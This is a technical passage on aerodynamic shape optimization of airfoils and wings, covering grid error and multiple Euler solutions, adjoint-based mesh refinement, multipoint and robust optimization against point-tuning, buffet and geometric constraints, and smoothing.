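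The coarse grid made all seven airfoils look worse than they were, especially the blunt-nosed ones, so these results don't show that the groups' optimizers profited from coarse grids. Such an error steers an optimizer away from blunt leading edges and may make it miss a real improvement, much as a fully turbulent RANS code overpredicts the drag of laminar airfoils. The two ONERA shapes were optimized on grids with 65,536 cells, as many as the coarse grid here, and one of them still had the lowest drag on the fine grid. It is hard to find a clear published case of an airfoil whose predicted gain came from a coarse grid or artificial dissipation and vanished on a finer grid. The mechanism is plausible, and the channel and one-dimensional stream examples demonstrate it, but the evidence for airfoils so far shows wrong rankings and missed improvements.

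### Whether the low drag is real

The low drag is correct under the Euler equations, and several tests that should reveal an exploited error found none. In the final calculations, the drag of every airfoil falls each time the grid is refined, as it should. Another group had already seen similar behavior in one of the airfoils with an entirely different code, so elsA did not cause it.

The high-drag solution is also correct. At Mach 0.85, airfoil 2 has either 32 or about 90 drag counts on the fine grid. Both are far below the original's 471, so most of the predicted improvement remains on either branch, but a designer who reports only the lower figure may understate the airfoil's drag. C(x), defined earlier, therefore no longer has a single value for each shape. The optimizers in the benchmark always ended on the lower branch, but Destarac and colleagues warn that in general two values for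 one shape could keep an optimizer from converging.

A very small drop in speed is also enough to lose the low drag. On the fine grid, airfoil 7 began to leave the low-drag branch at about Mach 0.8494, some 0.0006 below the design value. At cruising altitude, where the speed of sound is about 295 meters per second, that is a drop of less than 0.2 meters per second. Because of the hysteresis, returning to Mach 0.85 would not restore the low drag. The aircraft would have to fly slightly faster than that and then slow down again.

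This is an extreme form of point-tuning, and the usual check can miss part of it because the drag found at the design point is low when the Mach number is swept downward and high when it is swept upward. Airfoil 5 has no such jump in drag, but at 85 counts it is among the worst of the seven. Destarac and colleagues saw this as a sign that achieving very low drag at a single transonic condition may lead to instability nearby.

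Jameson described airfoils with more than one Euler solution in 1991, and warned in that paper that optimization does not necessarily lead to a good design. In 2012, Jameson, Vassberg and Ou published further examples of the same type as the benchmark airfoils. *Stability of Inviscid Flow over Airfoils Admitting Multiple Numerical Solutions* describes related work in which a symmetric airfoil at zero incidence has both symmetric and asymmetric flows. Chuen and Hafez (2021), in *Numerical simulations of transonic flows with non-unique solutions*, reproduced the effect with simple numerical schemes and with OVERFLOW, an established NASA code. Because many different codes have produced multiple solutions, a fault in any one code is unlikely to be the explanation.

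Adding friction does not reliably remove the problem. Destarac and colleagues report that Ou, Jameson and Vassberg also found multiple solutions in unsteady viscous flow and in flow over whole wings. In *Airfoils Admitting Anomalous Behavior of Lift Coefficient in Descending Transonic Flight* (2012), Kuzmin and Ryabinin used RANS with two turbulence models and found that small changes in flight conditions could abruptly change the lift. The airfoils they studied included one of Jameson's, but also one from the Boeing 737 and one of Whitcomb's, so the problem is not confined to shapes from an optimizer.

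*Multiple Solutions of Transonic Flow over NACA0012 Airfoil* reports that the original NACA 0012 buffets, both in a wind tunnel and in unsteady RANS calculations, within the narrow range of Mach numbers where potential-flow codes predict several solutions. The Euler equations had given only one solution for this airfoil under those conditions, but they gave several when the researchers thickened the airfoil by the computed displacement effect of its boundary layer. Where a steady code finds two solutions, the real flow may therefore oscillate instead of settling into either. No comparable wind-tunnel test of the seven benchmark shapes seems to exist.

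### Refining the grid during the optimization

The benchmark shows why testing the grid on the starting shape is not enough. Yet according to *Enabling Automated, Reliable and Efficient Aerodynamic Shape Optimization With Output-Based Adapted Meshes*, engineers typically study numerical error only before and after an optimization. Dalle and Fidkowski (2014) add that even a grid built to best practice does not guarantee accurate results, and that the best grid changes with the shape.

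A code can instead estimate the error at every step, using the adjoint vector ψ that it already needs for the gradient. Suppose it has computed a flow U on the working grid. It transfers U to a finer grid, where U does not quite satisfy the discretized equations, so the residual R(U) is not zero. The correction δU that would make it zero satisfies, to first order,

R(U) + (∂R/∂U) δU = 0.

This correction would change the drag by (∂C/∂U) δU. Solving for δU and inserting the definition of ψ gives

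C_fine ≈ C(U) − ψᵀR(U).

The last term estimates how far the working grid overstates the drag, without requiring a full flow solution on the finer grid. It is a sum over cells, and a cell contributes a lot if the computed flow violates the equations there and the drag is sensitive to that violation. The code divides the cells with the largest contributions and solves the flow again, so the grid becomes finer only where this matters for drag.

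Nemec and Aftosmis (2013), in *Output Error Estimates and Mesh Refinement in Aerodynamic Shape Optimization*, built error estimation and mesh refinement into an Euler-based optimizer. In a simple test with the angle of attack of a NACA 0012 at Mach 0.8 as the only design variable, they refined the grid eight times at every design step, from about 1,700 cells to 25,000. Early on, each step reduced the drag by far more than the estimated error, so the fine grid was unnecessary. Near the end, the reductions were smaller than the error, and the optimizer was responding to differences that the grid could not resolve. A better rule is to optimize on a coarse grid until the improvement falls to the size of the error before refining it.

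They tried this progressive approach on a supersonic body, adjusting ten radii to reproduce a target pressure signal below it. With about 350,000 cells, the computed signal was indistinguishable from the target on a plot, but the tip of the nose still had the wrong shape. With about 650,000 cells, the optimizer recovered the target shape. The whole run took roughly half as long as one that used the finest grid throughout.

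The error estimate can itself mislead. Nemec and Aftosmis gave the optimizer the objective (C_L − 0.55)², which is zero when the lift coefficient reaches 0.55. The adjoint of this objective is proportional to C_L − 0.55, so the estimated error vanishes at the target however poor the grid. They solved the problem by estimating the error ε in C_L itself. The error in the objective is then at most

|2(C_L − 0.55)ε| + ε²,

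which stays above zero at the target.

An error in lift matters for drag minimization as well. If the code overstates the lift, the real airfoil has to fly at a higher angle to carry the load, with more drag. Chen and Fidkowski therefore add the lift error to the drag error, multiplied by the rate at which drag changes with required lift. They tested this on an airfoil at Mach 0.5 and a Reynolds number of 5,000, with a lift coefficient of 0.1 and a tolerance of one count:

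| Grid | Computed drag (counts) | Estimated error from drag | Estimated error from lift | Change with a more accurate method | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined once, then fixed | 554.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| Refined for drag | 553.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.11 |
| Refined for drag and lift | 552.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.56 |

For the fifth column, they optimized again from each final shape with a more accurate discretization on the same grid. The estimates came close to the actual changes, and only the grid refined for both drag and lift met the tolerance. The fixed grid had been accurate enough for the starting shape, but its error grew as the shape changed, and the optimizer arrived at a noticeably different airfoil. Still, the gain was less than two counts in about 550 and took two and a half times the computing, which few designers would find worthwhile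 for a smooth flow like this one.

Error control matters more when there are shocks, because a shock moves or disappears as the shape changes, and a fixed grid may then have its small cells in the wrong place. Chen and Fidkowski (2017), in *Airfoil Shape Optimization Using Output-Based Adapted Meshes*, optimized a NACA 0012 with the Euler equations at Mach 0.8 and a lift coefficient of 0.4. The drag fell by 95%, from about 233 counts to 12. Because the error tolerance was no more than two counts, most of the remaining drag should come from the weak shock that was still visible, not from the grid. In their 2019 paper, a method that redistributes a fixed number of cells, instead of only adding them, reached a similar airfoil in about half the computing time.

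Other groups have used the same estimates differently. Chen and Fidkowski report that Hicken and Alonso refined the grid according to the error in the gradient, which directly affects where the optimizer stops. Li and Hartmann (2016), in *Adjoint-based error estimation and mesh refinement in an adjoint-based airfoil shape optimization*, applied error control to a transonic benchmark from the same AIAA group. *Variable-fidelity multipoint aerodynamic shape optimization with output-based adapted meshes* extends the method to several operating points and refines a separate grid for each.

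These methods all compare a grid with a finer grid for the same equations, so they cannot detect missing physics. They also need an accurate adjoint, but Lozano and Ponsin (2021) found that some adjoint solutions of the Euler equations do not converge near the surface of a wing as the grid is refined. The formula assumes that refinement changes the flow only slightly. On airfoil 2, refinement switched the flow to the other branch, with nearly three times the drag, which no linear correction could have predicted. An engineer can look for such a jump by sweeping the finished airfoil through the design Mach number in both directions, starting each calculation from the previous solution.

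## Multipoint and robust optimization

A sweep can expose point-tuning only after the optimizer has finished. To prevent it, engineers usually put several operating points into the objective, as Drela did for his airfoils with two, four and six points. A multipoint optimization minimizes the weighted sum

J(x) = w₁C₁(x) + w₂C₂(x) + … + w_r C_r(x),

where C_i is the computed drag of shape x at the i-th operating point and w_i is the weight of that point. The code adjusts the angle of attack separately at each point until the airfoil has the required lift.

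Drela's optimizer produced a bump on the airfoil for every operating point he sampled. He suggested that keeping the airfoil smooth requires the number of operating points to grow in proportion to the number of design variables. A shape with very many design variables would then need almost continuous sampling, which takes a great deal of computation.

### Why too few points leave drag to be saved elsewhere

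Li and colleagues proved a version of this hypothesis in the 2001 study whose Euler-optimized airfoils appeared earlier. Let g_i be the gradient of C_i, a list of m numbers. At the optimum, the weighted sum has no slope in any direction, so

w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w_r g_r = 0.

To leave the drag at all r sampled points unchanged to first order, a shape change d must satisfy g_i · d = 0 at each point. The equation above expresses g₁ in terms of the other gradients, so a d that meets this condition at points 2 to r also meets it at point 1. That leaves at most r − 1 independent conditions on the m components of d. If r is no larger than m, there are fewer conditions than unknowns, so a nonzero d exists.

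Suppose the drag has gradient g at a Mach number that the optimizer did not sample. Unless g · d is zero, a small step t along d changes the drag there in proportion to t, and one of the two directions lowers it. The drag at the sampled points changes only in proportion to t², so for a small enough step the gain exceeds the losses. The airfoil is therefore no longer optimal once the new Mach number is added to the sum, whatever weights the engineer chooses. The optimizer needs at least m + 1 points to rule this out.

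If the drag gradients at m + 1 sampled speeds together span all m directions, any design change that lowers drag at another speed will, to first order, raise it at one or more of the sampled speeds.

Fitting a straight line to the curve u² between u = 0 and u = 1 shows the same effect with two variables, the height and slope of the line. The squared error at each u takes the place of drag. A line that matches the curve at both ends is too high by 0.25 in the middle, and its mean squared error over the range is 1/30. Lowering the line by a small amount δ adds only δ² to the squared error at each end, while the squared error in the middle falls by about δ/2. Lowering it by 1/6 gives the best fit, with a mean squared error of 1/180.

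Other choices of points give different results:

| Sampled values of u | Relative weights | Mean squared error over the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | any | 1/30 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/80 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1, 4, 1 | 1/180 |
| 0.211, 0.789 | any | 1/180 |

With equal weights, three points leave more than twice the smallest possible error, even though they outnumber the variables. Two well-placed points reach the minimum. The proof also applies to that last line, because lowering it further would reduce the error in the middle but increase it near the ends, and the average would not improve.

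The proof shows that some other Mach number offers a gain, but not that the gain is large or that the average over the range would improve. In *Robust airfoil optimization to achieve drag reduction*, the journal version of the study, Li, Huyse and Padula (2002) stated the result more cautiously and called using more points than variables "one acceptable choice". Designers have difficulty choosing the best positions and weights for the points because these depend on how drag varies with speed, which changes with the shape.

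### Average, worst case and even improvement

With enough points and suitable weights, the weighted sum approximates the average drag over a range of Mach numbers,

∫ C(x, M) p(M) dM,

where p(M) is the probability density of flying at Mach number M. Minimizing this average (the expected value) is one form of robust optimization. Li and colleagues list three other goals that engineers describe with the same word. An optimizer can minimize the variation in performance, make the worst case as good as possible, or improve performance consistently over the whole range. Invented drag figures for three airfoils, in counts, show how much the choice matters:

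| Airfoil | Mach 0.70 | Mach 0.75 | Mach 0.80 | Average | Worst | Smallest improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 110 | 180 | 130 | 180 | – |
| A | 102 | 90 | 120 | 104 | 120 | −2% |
| B | 112 | 112 | 112 | 112 | 112 | −12% |
| C | 85 | 93 | 153 | 110 | 153 | 15% |

Airfoil A has the lowest average drag. B has the best worst case and no variation, but it has more drag than the original at two of the three speeds. Only C improves on the original at all three. Schillings, in a thesis on aerodynamic design under uncertainty, warns that worst-case optimization can produce overly conservative designs. The thesis concentrates instead on chance constraints, which a design must meet with a stated probability, and on semi-infinite formulations, in which a limit must hold at every condition in a continuous range.

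The average depends on p(M), which the designer has to estimate. Distributionally robust optimization allows for a wrong estimate by minimizing the highest average that any plausible distribution could produce. Suppose the designer expects the aircraft to spend a fraction q_i of its flight at condition i, but the true fraction is q_i(1 + δ_i). The fractions must still add up to one, so Σq_iδ_i = 0. Let the designer also assume that the estimate is not too far off, with Σq_iδ_i² ≤ ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the highest possible average drag is then

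C̄ + ρσ,

where C̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the drag under the original estimate. (This holds as long as ρ is small enough that no fraction becomes negative.) Protection against a wrong distribution therefore amounts to a penalty on variation, much like the variance term that Jofre and Doostan added for uncertain turbulence models.

In the table, A's drag has a standard deviation of 12.3 counts if each speed is equally likely. At ρ = 0, A is the better design because its average drag is lower. B becomes better at ρ = 0.65, where the aircraft spends 61% of its flight at Mach 0.80 under the least favorable distribution, instead of a third. A is the better choice for a designer who thinks such a large misjudgment is unlikely.

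No code can compute any of these objectives exactly, because it would need the drag at infinitely many Mach numbers. The engineer has to sample Mach numbers, and the optimizer again tunes the airfoil to the sampled points. Li and colleagues showed that switching from the average to the worst case does not prevent this. If an airfoil minimizes a weighted sum of the sampled drags, and the drag at each point is divided by its value for that airfoil, the airfoil's scaled drags all equal one. The airfoil then also satisfies the optimality conditions for minimizing the largest scaled drag. A sampled worst-case objective can therefore lead to the same tuned airfoil as a weighted sum.

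### Moving the sampled points

According to Li and colleagues, Huyse and Lewis attributed point-tuning to the difference between the integral of drag over the Mach range and the sum that approximates it. The sum puts no limit on drag between the sampled Mach numbers, so the optimizer can create narrow dips in drag at the sampled points that barely change the integral. To prevent this, they shifted the points randomly at every optimization step, so that a dip that lowers the sum at one step no longer falls at a sampled point at the next.

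In *Free-form Airfoil Shape Optimization Under Uncertainty Using Maximum Expected Value*, Huyse (2001) applied this statistical approach to the NACA 0012 between Mach 0.7 and 0.8. The probability distribution sets the weights, so more likely speeds count for more. Huyse tried uniform, bell-shaped and lopsided distributions.

The same study tried a cheaper approximation, the second-order second-moment method. Expanding the drag around the mean Mach number M̄ gives

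average drag ≈ C(M̄) + ½σ_M² C″(M̄),

where σ_M is the standard deviation of the Mach number and C″ is the curvature of the drag curve. This needs drag and curvature at only one speed, and it penalizes the sharp cusp that a single-point optimization tends to produce. But the formula relies on what happens near M̄. It even rewards a drag curve that peaks there, since negative curvature lowers the estimate, and a steep drag rise further away may not affect it.

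Moving the points also makes it harder to decide when to stop the optimization, because the objective changes from step to step. A drop in the computed average may only mean that the latest Mach numbers were favorable.

### The profile method

Li and colleagues wanted to keep the points fixed and still avoid dips. A plot of drag against Mach number at constant lift is the airfoil's profile, and their profile method tries to lower the whole curve evenly. At each step, the code computes the current drag C_i and its gradient at every sampled point. The method then uses the gradients to find a change in shape that minimizes the largest of the ratios

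predicted C_i / current C_i.

Dividing by the current drag gives each point an adaptive weight of 1/C_i, which the method updates after every step. The method limits each step so that the predicted drag falls by a fixed percentage at all points together. If several shape changes achieve this, it uses the smallest, on the assumption that the original airfoil was reasonable.

The designer chooses the percentage by which each step should reduce drag. Li and colleagues suggest aiming for about 1% if the code has a numerical error of 0.5%, because a smaller predicted gain could be an artifact of that error. A much larger step would go beyond the range in which the gradients predict drag well. The method stops when drag increases at one of the design points and the total reduction in a step has become insignificant.

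Their test was the Euler optimization of the NACA 0012 described earlier, with 20 design variables. They sampled three, four or eight evenly spaced speeds between Mach 0.7 and 0.8 and aimed to reduce drag by 5% per step. The design variables of the three optimized airfoils differed from each other by only 1% to 3%, and from those of the NACA 0012 by roughly 25%. All three airfoils were smooth, and their drag profiles had no dips at the sampled speeds.

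For comparison, they optimized the same airfoil with fixed weights and with randomly moving points. They then computed the drag of each result at 24 Mach numbers:

| Method | Sampled points | Reduction in average drag | Smallest reduction at any speed | Largest reduction at any speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile method | 3 | 70.2% | 5.1% | 82.9% |
| Profile method | 4 | 69.7% | 1.4% | 82.7% |
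| Profile method | 8 | 67.9% | 4.1% | 82.6% |
| Fixed points and weights | 4 | 81.1% | 46.2% | 89.4% |
| Randomly moving points | 4 | 82.6% | 49.6% | 89.4% |

The ordinary multipoint airfoil's drag dipped visibly at its four sampled speeds, but it was lower than that of the profile-optimized airfoils throughout the Mach range. This point-tuning did little harm here, and avoiding it with the profile method added more drag than the tuning did. Moving the points removed the dips and improved the average by another 1.5 percentage points. *Probabilistic Approach to Free-Form Airfoil Shape Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Li, Lewis and colleagues, 2002) states that multipoint optimization has proven unable to remedy point-tuning, but that is hard to accept without qualification given these results.

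The profile method did worse because it requires every sampled point to improve at every step. Li and colleagues explain that it stopped where the local gradients indicated no change that would lower drag at all speeds, so it could not reach the better airfoils. A designer who starts from a poor airfoil may have to accept more drag at one speed temporarily to reach a much better shape.

The proof also applies when the weights are updated. Where no shape change lowers drag at all the sampled points at once, some set of nonnegative weights makes the weighted gradients sum to zero, and the proof can start from that equation. With four points and 20 variables, a direction d still exists at the end of the optimization. The airfoils' smoothness must therefore be due partly to the path the optimizer took, in small, even steps from a smooth shape. The fixed-weight run also suggests this, since its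 profile had no dips after 25 steps and acquired them only toward the end, at about step 33.

*Options for Robust Airfoil Optimization Under Uncertainty*, by Padula and Li, made the comparison more systematic by running the options in one program from the same starting airfoil. Four fixed Mach numbers and four that moved by up to 0.04 gave very similar drag profiles after 30 steps. Padula and Li then compared four fixed points with 21, one more than the number of variables. Neither run required drag to fall at every point. After 50 steps the two profiles were nearly identical, although ten steps with 21 points took as much computation as 50 steps with four.

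Four points were enough for this airfoil, even without requiring equal improvement at each point. Padula and Li credit their method's success to the choice of direction and the adjustable step size. The four-point run also kept the rule of taking the smallest adequate shape change, which makes the optimizer less likely to add waves that contribute little.

All these Euler results came from a grid with 124 points around the airfoil. The coarse grid in the 2013 benchmark was finer than this, yet it overstated the drag of the optimized shapes by 12 to 40 counts. Some of the differences between the methods may therefore come from spurious drag.

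### Tests with viscous flow

Padula, Gumbert and Li's *Aerospace Applications of Optimization under Uncertainty* describes a test of the profile method with a RANS code. The test started from the RAE 2822 airfoil and used the same lift coefficient and four Mach numbers as Drela's four-point optimization. The optimizer could move 35 control points within thickness limits. The last five points near the trailing edge had to move as a group.

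After ten steps, each with a target drag reduction of 3%, drag was lower both at the four sampled Mach numbers and between them. The improvement was largest at the highest speed and modest below Mach 0.73, the airfoil's original design speed. The new airfoil was fairly smooth, while Drela's had four slight bumps. That is encouraging, but the two studies used different codes and constraints, and ten small steps may have been too few for bumps to form.

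Inaccurate gradients can also create bumps. Padula and colleagues found that noise in the gradients led to random shape changes, and that once a bump appeared, the optimizer could not remove it and tended to add more. They concluded that a practical version of the method should smooth the airfoil during optimization.

Fine control over the shape makes this worse. If an optimizer halves the length of a surface wave but keeps its height, the slope doubles and the curvature quadruples. A change of a fraction of a millimeter can then alter the pressures so much that the gradient no longer predicts the drag. In *Using High Resolution Design Spaces for Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Li and Padula (2004) identify such inaccurate predictions as one reason ordinary optimizers can fail with many variables. They again required drag to fall at every design point and used the smallest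 shape change that would achieve this.

The Langley group also tried airfoils that expert designers had already refined. In slides for a conference talk, Padula and Li (2002) report a viscous optimization with 82 design variables and five operating points chosen by the experts. Five steps reduced drag by 5 to 9 counts at those points and also reduced it at other points. Li and Padula (2003), in *Robust Airfoil Optimization in High Resolution Design Space*, state that their method matched or improved on the best results of traditional design for several advanced airfoils. These are the developers' own assessments, and the gains are computed. Even so, the 2002 optimization used far fewer points than the 83 that the proof seems to require for 82 variables.

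### Whole wings and limits away from cruise

Optimizing a wing at m + 1 operating points would take an impractical amount of computation. Lyu and colleagues used 720 design variables, so they would have needed 721 points. They estimated that an optimization takes about as much computation as 100 flow simulations, so 721 points would require about 72,000 simulations, on grids with up to 28.8 million cells.

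Lyu and colleagues reduced the drag of the Common Research Model, the NASA airliner geometry, by 8.5% in a single-point optimization. They also ran a multipoint optimization and considered its wing the more realistic design. The single-point figure is therefore better evidence of how well the optimizer works than of how much fuel an airline could save.

Sampling more cruise conditions does not cover requirements that apply outside cruise, such as freedom from buffet, which begins when a strong shock separates the flow and starts to oscillate. European rules require an airliner to have a lift margin of at least 30% between cruise and the onset of buffet, enough for a steady turn at a bank angle of about 40 degrees. A wing that cruises at a lift coefficient of 0.50 must therefore remain free of buffet at 0.65.

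Kenway and Martins, in *Buffet-Onset Constraint Formulation for Aerodynamic Shape Optimization*, found that both single-point and multipoint optimizations of the Common Research Model with its fuselage and tail could leave the wing vulnerable to buffet. They give two reasons to impose a buffet constraint rather than add the drag at the higher lift to the weighted sum. First, the optimized wing may still have some buffet in exchange for lower cruise drag, and so fail the requirement. Second, minimizing the sum will produce a wing with more cruise drag than one that just meets the limit, because it keeps reducing drag at the higher lift even after the wing is free of buffet. That further reduction has no benefit, since the wing rarely flies in that condition.

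The optimizer can also exploit a poorly chosen buffet constraint. A common way to estimate buffet onset is to extend the straight part of the curve of lift against angle of attack, shift that line by 0.1 degrees, and find where the actual curve crosses it. Kenway and Martins rejected this as a constraint partly because the optimizer could move the crossing by altering the curve at low lift, without delaying separation.

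They chose to measure the separated area directly. Let θ be the angle between the flow next to the surface and the oncoming air. Where the flow has separated and reversed, cos θ is negative. Counting the grid cells with reversed flow would make the area jump as each cell switched, which a gradient method cannot handle, so they used the smooth function

χ = 1 / (1 + e^(2k(cos θ + λ))),

with k = 10. The constant λ shifts the threshold. With λ = 0, χ is 0.12 when cos θ is 0.1 and 0.88 when it is −0.1. Adding up χ over the wing and dividing by the reference area gives a single number that the optimizer must keep below a limit at 1.3 times the cruise lift. With this constraint, the optimized wings met the buffet requirement.

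The method needs only a steady RANS solution at each condition. Simulating the oscillating shock hundreds of times would take far too much computation. Kenway and Martins checked the method against the shifted-line estimate and wind-tunnel data, but they acknowledge that researchers disagree about how well steady RANS predicts buffet. If the turbulence model predicts separation too late, the optimizer can satisfy the constraint with a wing that buffets in flight.

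Constraints can also allow for uncertainty. Padula and colleagues describe a flexible wing with small random errors in four variables, the thickness and camber of the section at the root and the size of the structure in two zones near it. The optimizer maximized the lift-to-drag ratio, and each constraint had the form

g + kσ ≤ 0,

where g is negative when the wing satisfies the requirement, σ is the standard deviation of g, and k sets the safety margin. For k = 0, the optimizer goes right up to the limit, and about half of the wings built to that design would violate it. If the errors are normally distributed, k = 1, 2 and 3 give probabilities of 84%, 98% and 99.9% of meeting the requirement. The margins changed the design variables substantially but had little effect on the lift-to-drag ratio.

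### Cost, weights and shared errors

Computation grows with the number of uncertain quantities as well as the number of Mach numbers. Combining five values each of Mach number, lift coefficient and Reynolds number gives 125 operating points. Parallel computers reduce the running time but not the total computation. In tests by Li and colleagues, a step took about five minutes regardless of the number of points, provided each point had two processors.

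Padula and Li suggest fixing the less important quantities and sampling the rest sparsely, which they expect to work if the uncertain quantities are not correlated. But Mach number and lift coefficient are usually correlated, because an aircraft at a given weight and altitude needs a lower lift coefficient when it flies faster. A designer can avoid the correlation by sampling speed, weight and altitude and calculating the lift coefficient from them.

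The designer also has to choose the weights, which Drela regarded as arbitrary and hard to set without experience. With a probability distribution, the designer has to choose the distribution instead. *Comparing optimization under uncertainty and multi-point optimization for airfoil shape design* describes XFOIL optimizations in which the flight speed follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve over a limited range. The designer has to set that range and the two numbers that determine the curve's shape. Flight records can supply these for an existing type of aircraft, but a new type may fly different routes.

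The chosen speed range determines which drag increases the objective penalizes. When Li and colleagues repeated their test at a lift coefficient of 0.2 instead of 0.4, the NACA 0012 was already close to the best shape at low Mach numbers, so the optimizer could not reduce drag at every speed. It increased drag slightly around Mach 0.73 and moved the lowest point of the drag curve to about Mach 0.78. This trade suits an aircraft that cruises at Mach 0.78 but not one that cruises at 0.73. The objective places no limit on drag outside the chosen range, and Drela advised sampling somewhat beyond the speeds at which the aircraft will fly.

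Even a perfect choice of points and weights leaves the errors of the analysis code. The computed drag C_i is again the true drag T_i plus the code's error e_i, so if the weights add up to one, the optimizer minimizes

Σw_iT_i + Σw_ie_i.

Averaging does not reduce an error that has the same value e(x) at every point. It does reduce independent errors, but errors at neighboring flight conditions are rarely independent, because the same grid and the same omitted physics produce them. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of one count at each of nine points and a correlation of 0.8 between any two. The average then has a standard deviation of √(0.8 + 0.2/9), or 0.91 counts, which is only 9% lower than at a single point and takes nine times the computation.

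Moving the design points does not make up for a missing boundary layer. Huyse and Lewis's method changed the Mach numbers at every step in the Euler tests, but none of the calculations included a boundary layer.

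## Constraining the shape and checking with a better model

Well-chosen operating points and weights describe where the aircraft flies, but not what the wing has to hold or what a workshop can build. An optimizer will violate both requirements to reduce drag by a few counts. The resulting airfoil may be unusable even if the code predicts its drag correctly at every condition that matters.

### Requirements missing from the problem

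In his first attempt on the DAE-11, Drela used 40 shape variables and fixed only the lift coefficient. After some steps the airfoil had become very thin and its trailing edge re-entrant, meaning that the outline cut back into the airfoil. He expected something of the kind, and added five constraints that held the original airfoil's values:

| Fixed quantity | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Thickness at 33% of the chord | 12.8% of the chord | Room for the structure |
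| Thickness at 90% of the chord | 1.4% of the chord | Room for the structure |
| Trailing-edge angle | 6.25° | A trailing edge that someone can build |
| Leading-edge angle | 180° | No sharp, chisel-like nose |
| Pitching-moment coefficient | −0.133 | No extra nose-down moment, which would make the wing heavier |

He needed several attempts to arrive at this list. For example, the optimizer drove the design strongly toward a larger nose-down moment, which adds no drag but requires a much heavier structure on a human-powered aircraft.

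Each constraint removes one free variable. If g is the gradient of the drag and h the gradient of the thickness at some station, the optimizer can keep that thickness fixed, to first order, by following

g − λh, with λ = (g · h)/(h · h),

instead of g. At the optimum, λ (the Lagrange multiplier) is the change in drag for each unit of added thickness. A designer can therefore read off what each requirement costs before deciding whether to relax it.

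On the RAE 2822, Drela at first fixed the two edge angles and the thickness at one station, 35% of the chord. The computed drag fell by 40%, or 71 of the original 178 counts. The airfoil had the required thickness at that station but was much thinner on average across the spar box, the wide structural box inside an airliner's wing. This led him to use the strain constraint described earlier, which reduced the gain to 37%, so about 5 of the 71 counts had come from removing structure.

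The strain constraint was also incomplete, which led to the hollow in the lower surface. Drela concluded that optimization is still cut-and-try, except that the designer now revises the problem statement instead of the shape. The computed drag doesn't show that a requirement is missing, so someone has to look at the airfoil and recognize that its shape is unacceptable.

### Limiting the number of shapes

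A designer can rule out many odd shapes at once by giving the optimizer fewer to choose from. Vanderplaats and Hicks, in *Numerical Airfoil Optimization Using a Reduced Number of Design Coordinates*, built the airfoil from a small set of basis shapes Y₁ to Y_n,

y(x) = a₁Y₁(x) + a₂Y₂(x) + … + a_nY_n(x),

so that the optimizer sets only the amount a_i of each. If none of the basis shapes contains a narrow bump, a few of them are unlikely to combine into one. The best airfoil may of course need a feature that none of them has.

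Drela's results show that limiting the number of design variables can help or hurt. An early limit would have helped when he optimized the DAE-11 at one operating point. With six operating points, a limit of 20 variables would have given up some of the gain, though part of that gain came from the bumps. He saw no way to know the right number of variables in advance.

He and colleagues agree that no theoretical test can show whether a set of variables is adequate. Engineers sometimes check whether the variables can reproduce a known airfoil, but this doesn't show that they can produce the optimal one, which is not yet known. Adding variables to be safe lengthens the run and allows fine waves in the surface that can stop the flow code from converging.

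Their remedy is to start with few control points and add more during the run. They describe the shape with B-splines, smooth curves that control points pull into position. Inserting a new point shifts its neighbors slightly in such a way that the curve itself stays the same, so the drag does not jump. To decide where to insert it, the method tries every interval and computes

½ Σ_i (∂f/∂y_i − Σ_j ∂g_j/∂y_i)²,

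where f is the objective, y_i are the design variables and g_j the active constraints. It then keeps the candidate with the highest value. The airfoil has not changed, so the existing adjoint solution supplies all these gradients without another flow calculation.

Adding control points gradually saves time early on and makes the search more stable, but it offers little protection against model exploitation. The formula favors places where the computed drag responds strongly, and the computed drag responds just as strongly to an error in the code as to real physics.

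### Curvature limits and smoothing

A limit on curvature restricts narrow features and leaves broad ones almost free. A wave of height h with k half-waves along a surface of length s has a maximum curvature of about

h(kπ/s)².

For a given limit on added curvature, the permitted height therefore falls as 1/k². If the limit allows the first wave to be 20 mm high on a surface one meter long, it allows the twentieth only 0.05 mm. Drela regarded such a limit as another way of reducing the number of free variables, with the same drawback that nobody knows the right value beforehand. (He did scale his own waves by 1/k, which gives them all the same maximum slope. That improved the search, but scaling a variable doesn't limit it, and in theory the optimum stays where it was.)

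Some bumps are useful. In *On the Application of Contour Bumps for Transonic Drag Reduction*, Milholen and Owens used flow codes to design an airfoil and a family of fixed bumps meant to reduce its drag away from the design condition, then tested the result in a NASA Langley wind tunnel at a Reynolds number of 30 million. A curvature limit strict enough to remove Drela's bumps might rule these out too.

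Designers can also smooth the airfoil after optimization, and Drela found that optimized shapes usually need it. Slight irregularities have almost no effect on drag, so minimizing drag does not remove them. But smoothing can remove small features that produce part of the gain along with the harmless ripples. It can also violate a thickness limit that the optimizer had met. The engineer has to compute the drag again and may find that some of the improvement is gone.

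The Langley group preferred to keep the ripples from forming, with the rule, mentioned earlier, of taking the smallest shape change that achieves a chosen drag reduction. The reason it works is geometric. Let the gradient g predict a reduction of t for any shape change d with g · d = −t. Every such change has the form

d = −(t/|g|²)g + n, where g · n = 0,

and its squared length is t²/|g|² + |n|². The smallest change has n = 0. But n stands for all the changes that leave the predicted drag as it was, and most ripples are of this kind. With several operating points, n has to leave the drag unchanged at all of them, and the argument is the same.

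All the variants that Padula and Li tested produced smooth airfoils without later smoothing. But the variants are biased toward the starting shape. A flaw in that shape will remain if it adds little drag, and the optimizer moves toward a very different airfoil only in short steps.

Padula and Li wrote that the program would ideally also compare the predicted decrease in drag at each step with the decrease achieved, and use this to decide when to stop. They instead ran a fixed number of steps so that they could compare the variants.

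### Correcting a cheap model with a costly one

Constraints restrict the shape but do not correct the drag the code computes. Correcting the drag requires a better model, which the engineer can use during or after the optimization.

Re-analysis is done after the optimization and takes only a few runs of the better code. But if the predicted gain disappears, the engineer knows that the airfoil is poor and still has no better one. Model management runs the slower, better code at intervals during the optimization and uses a corrected version of the faster code in between. It is a disciplined way to use an Euler code as a first step, which is how Elliott and Peraire saw it.

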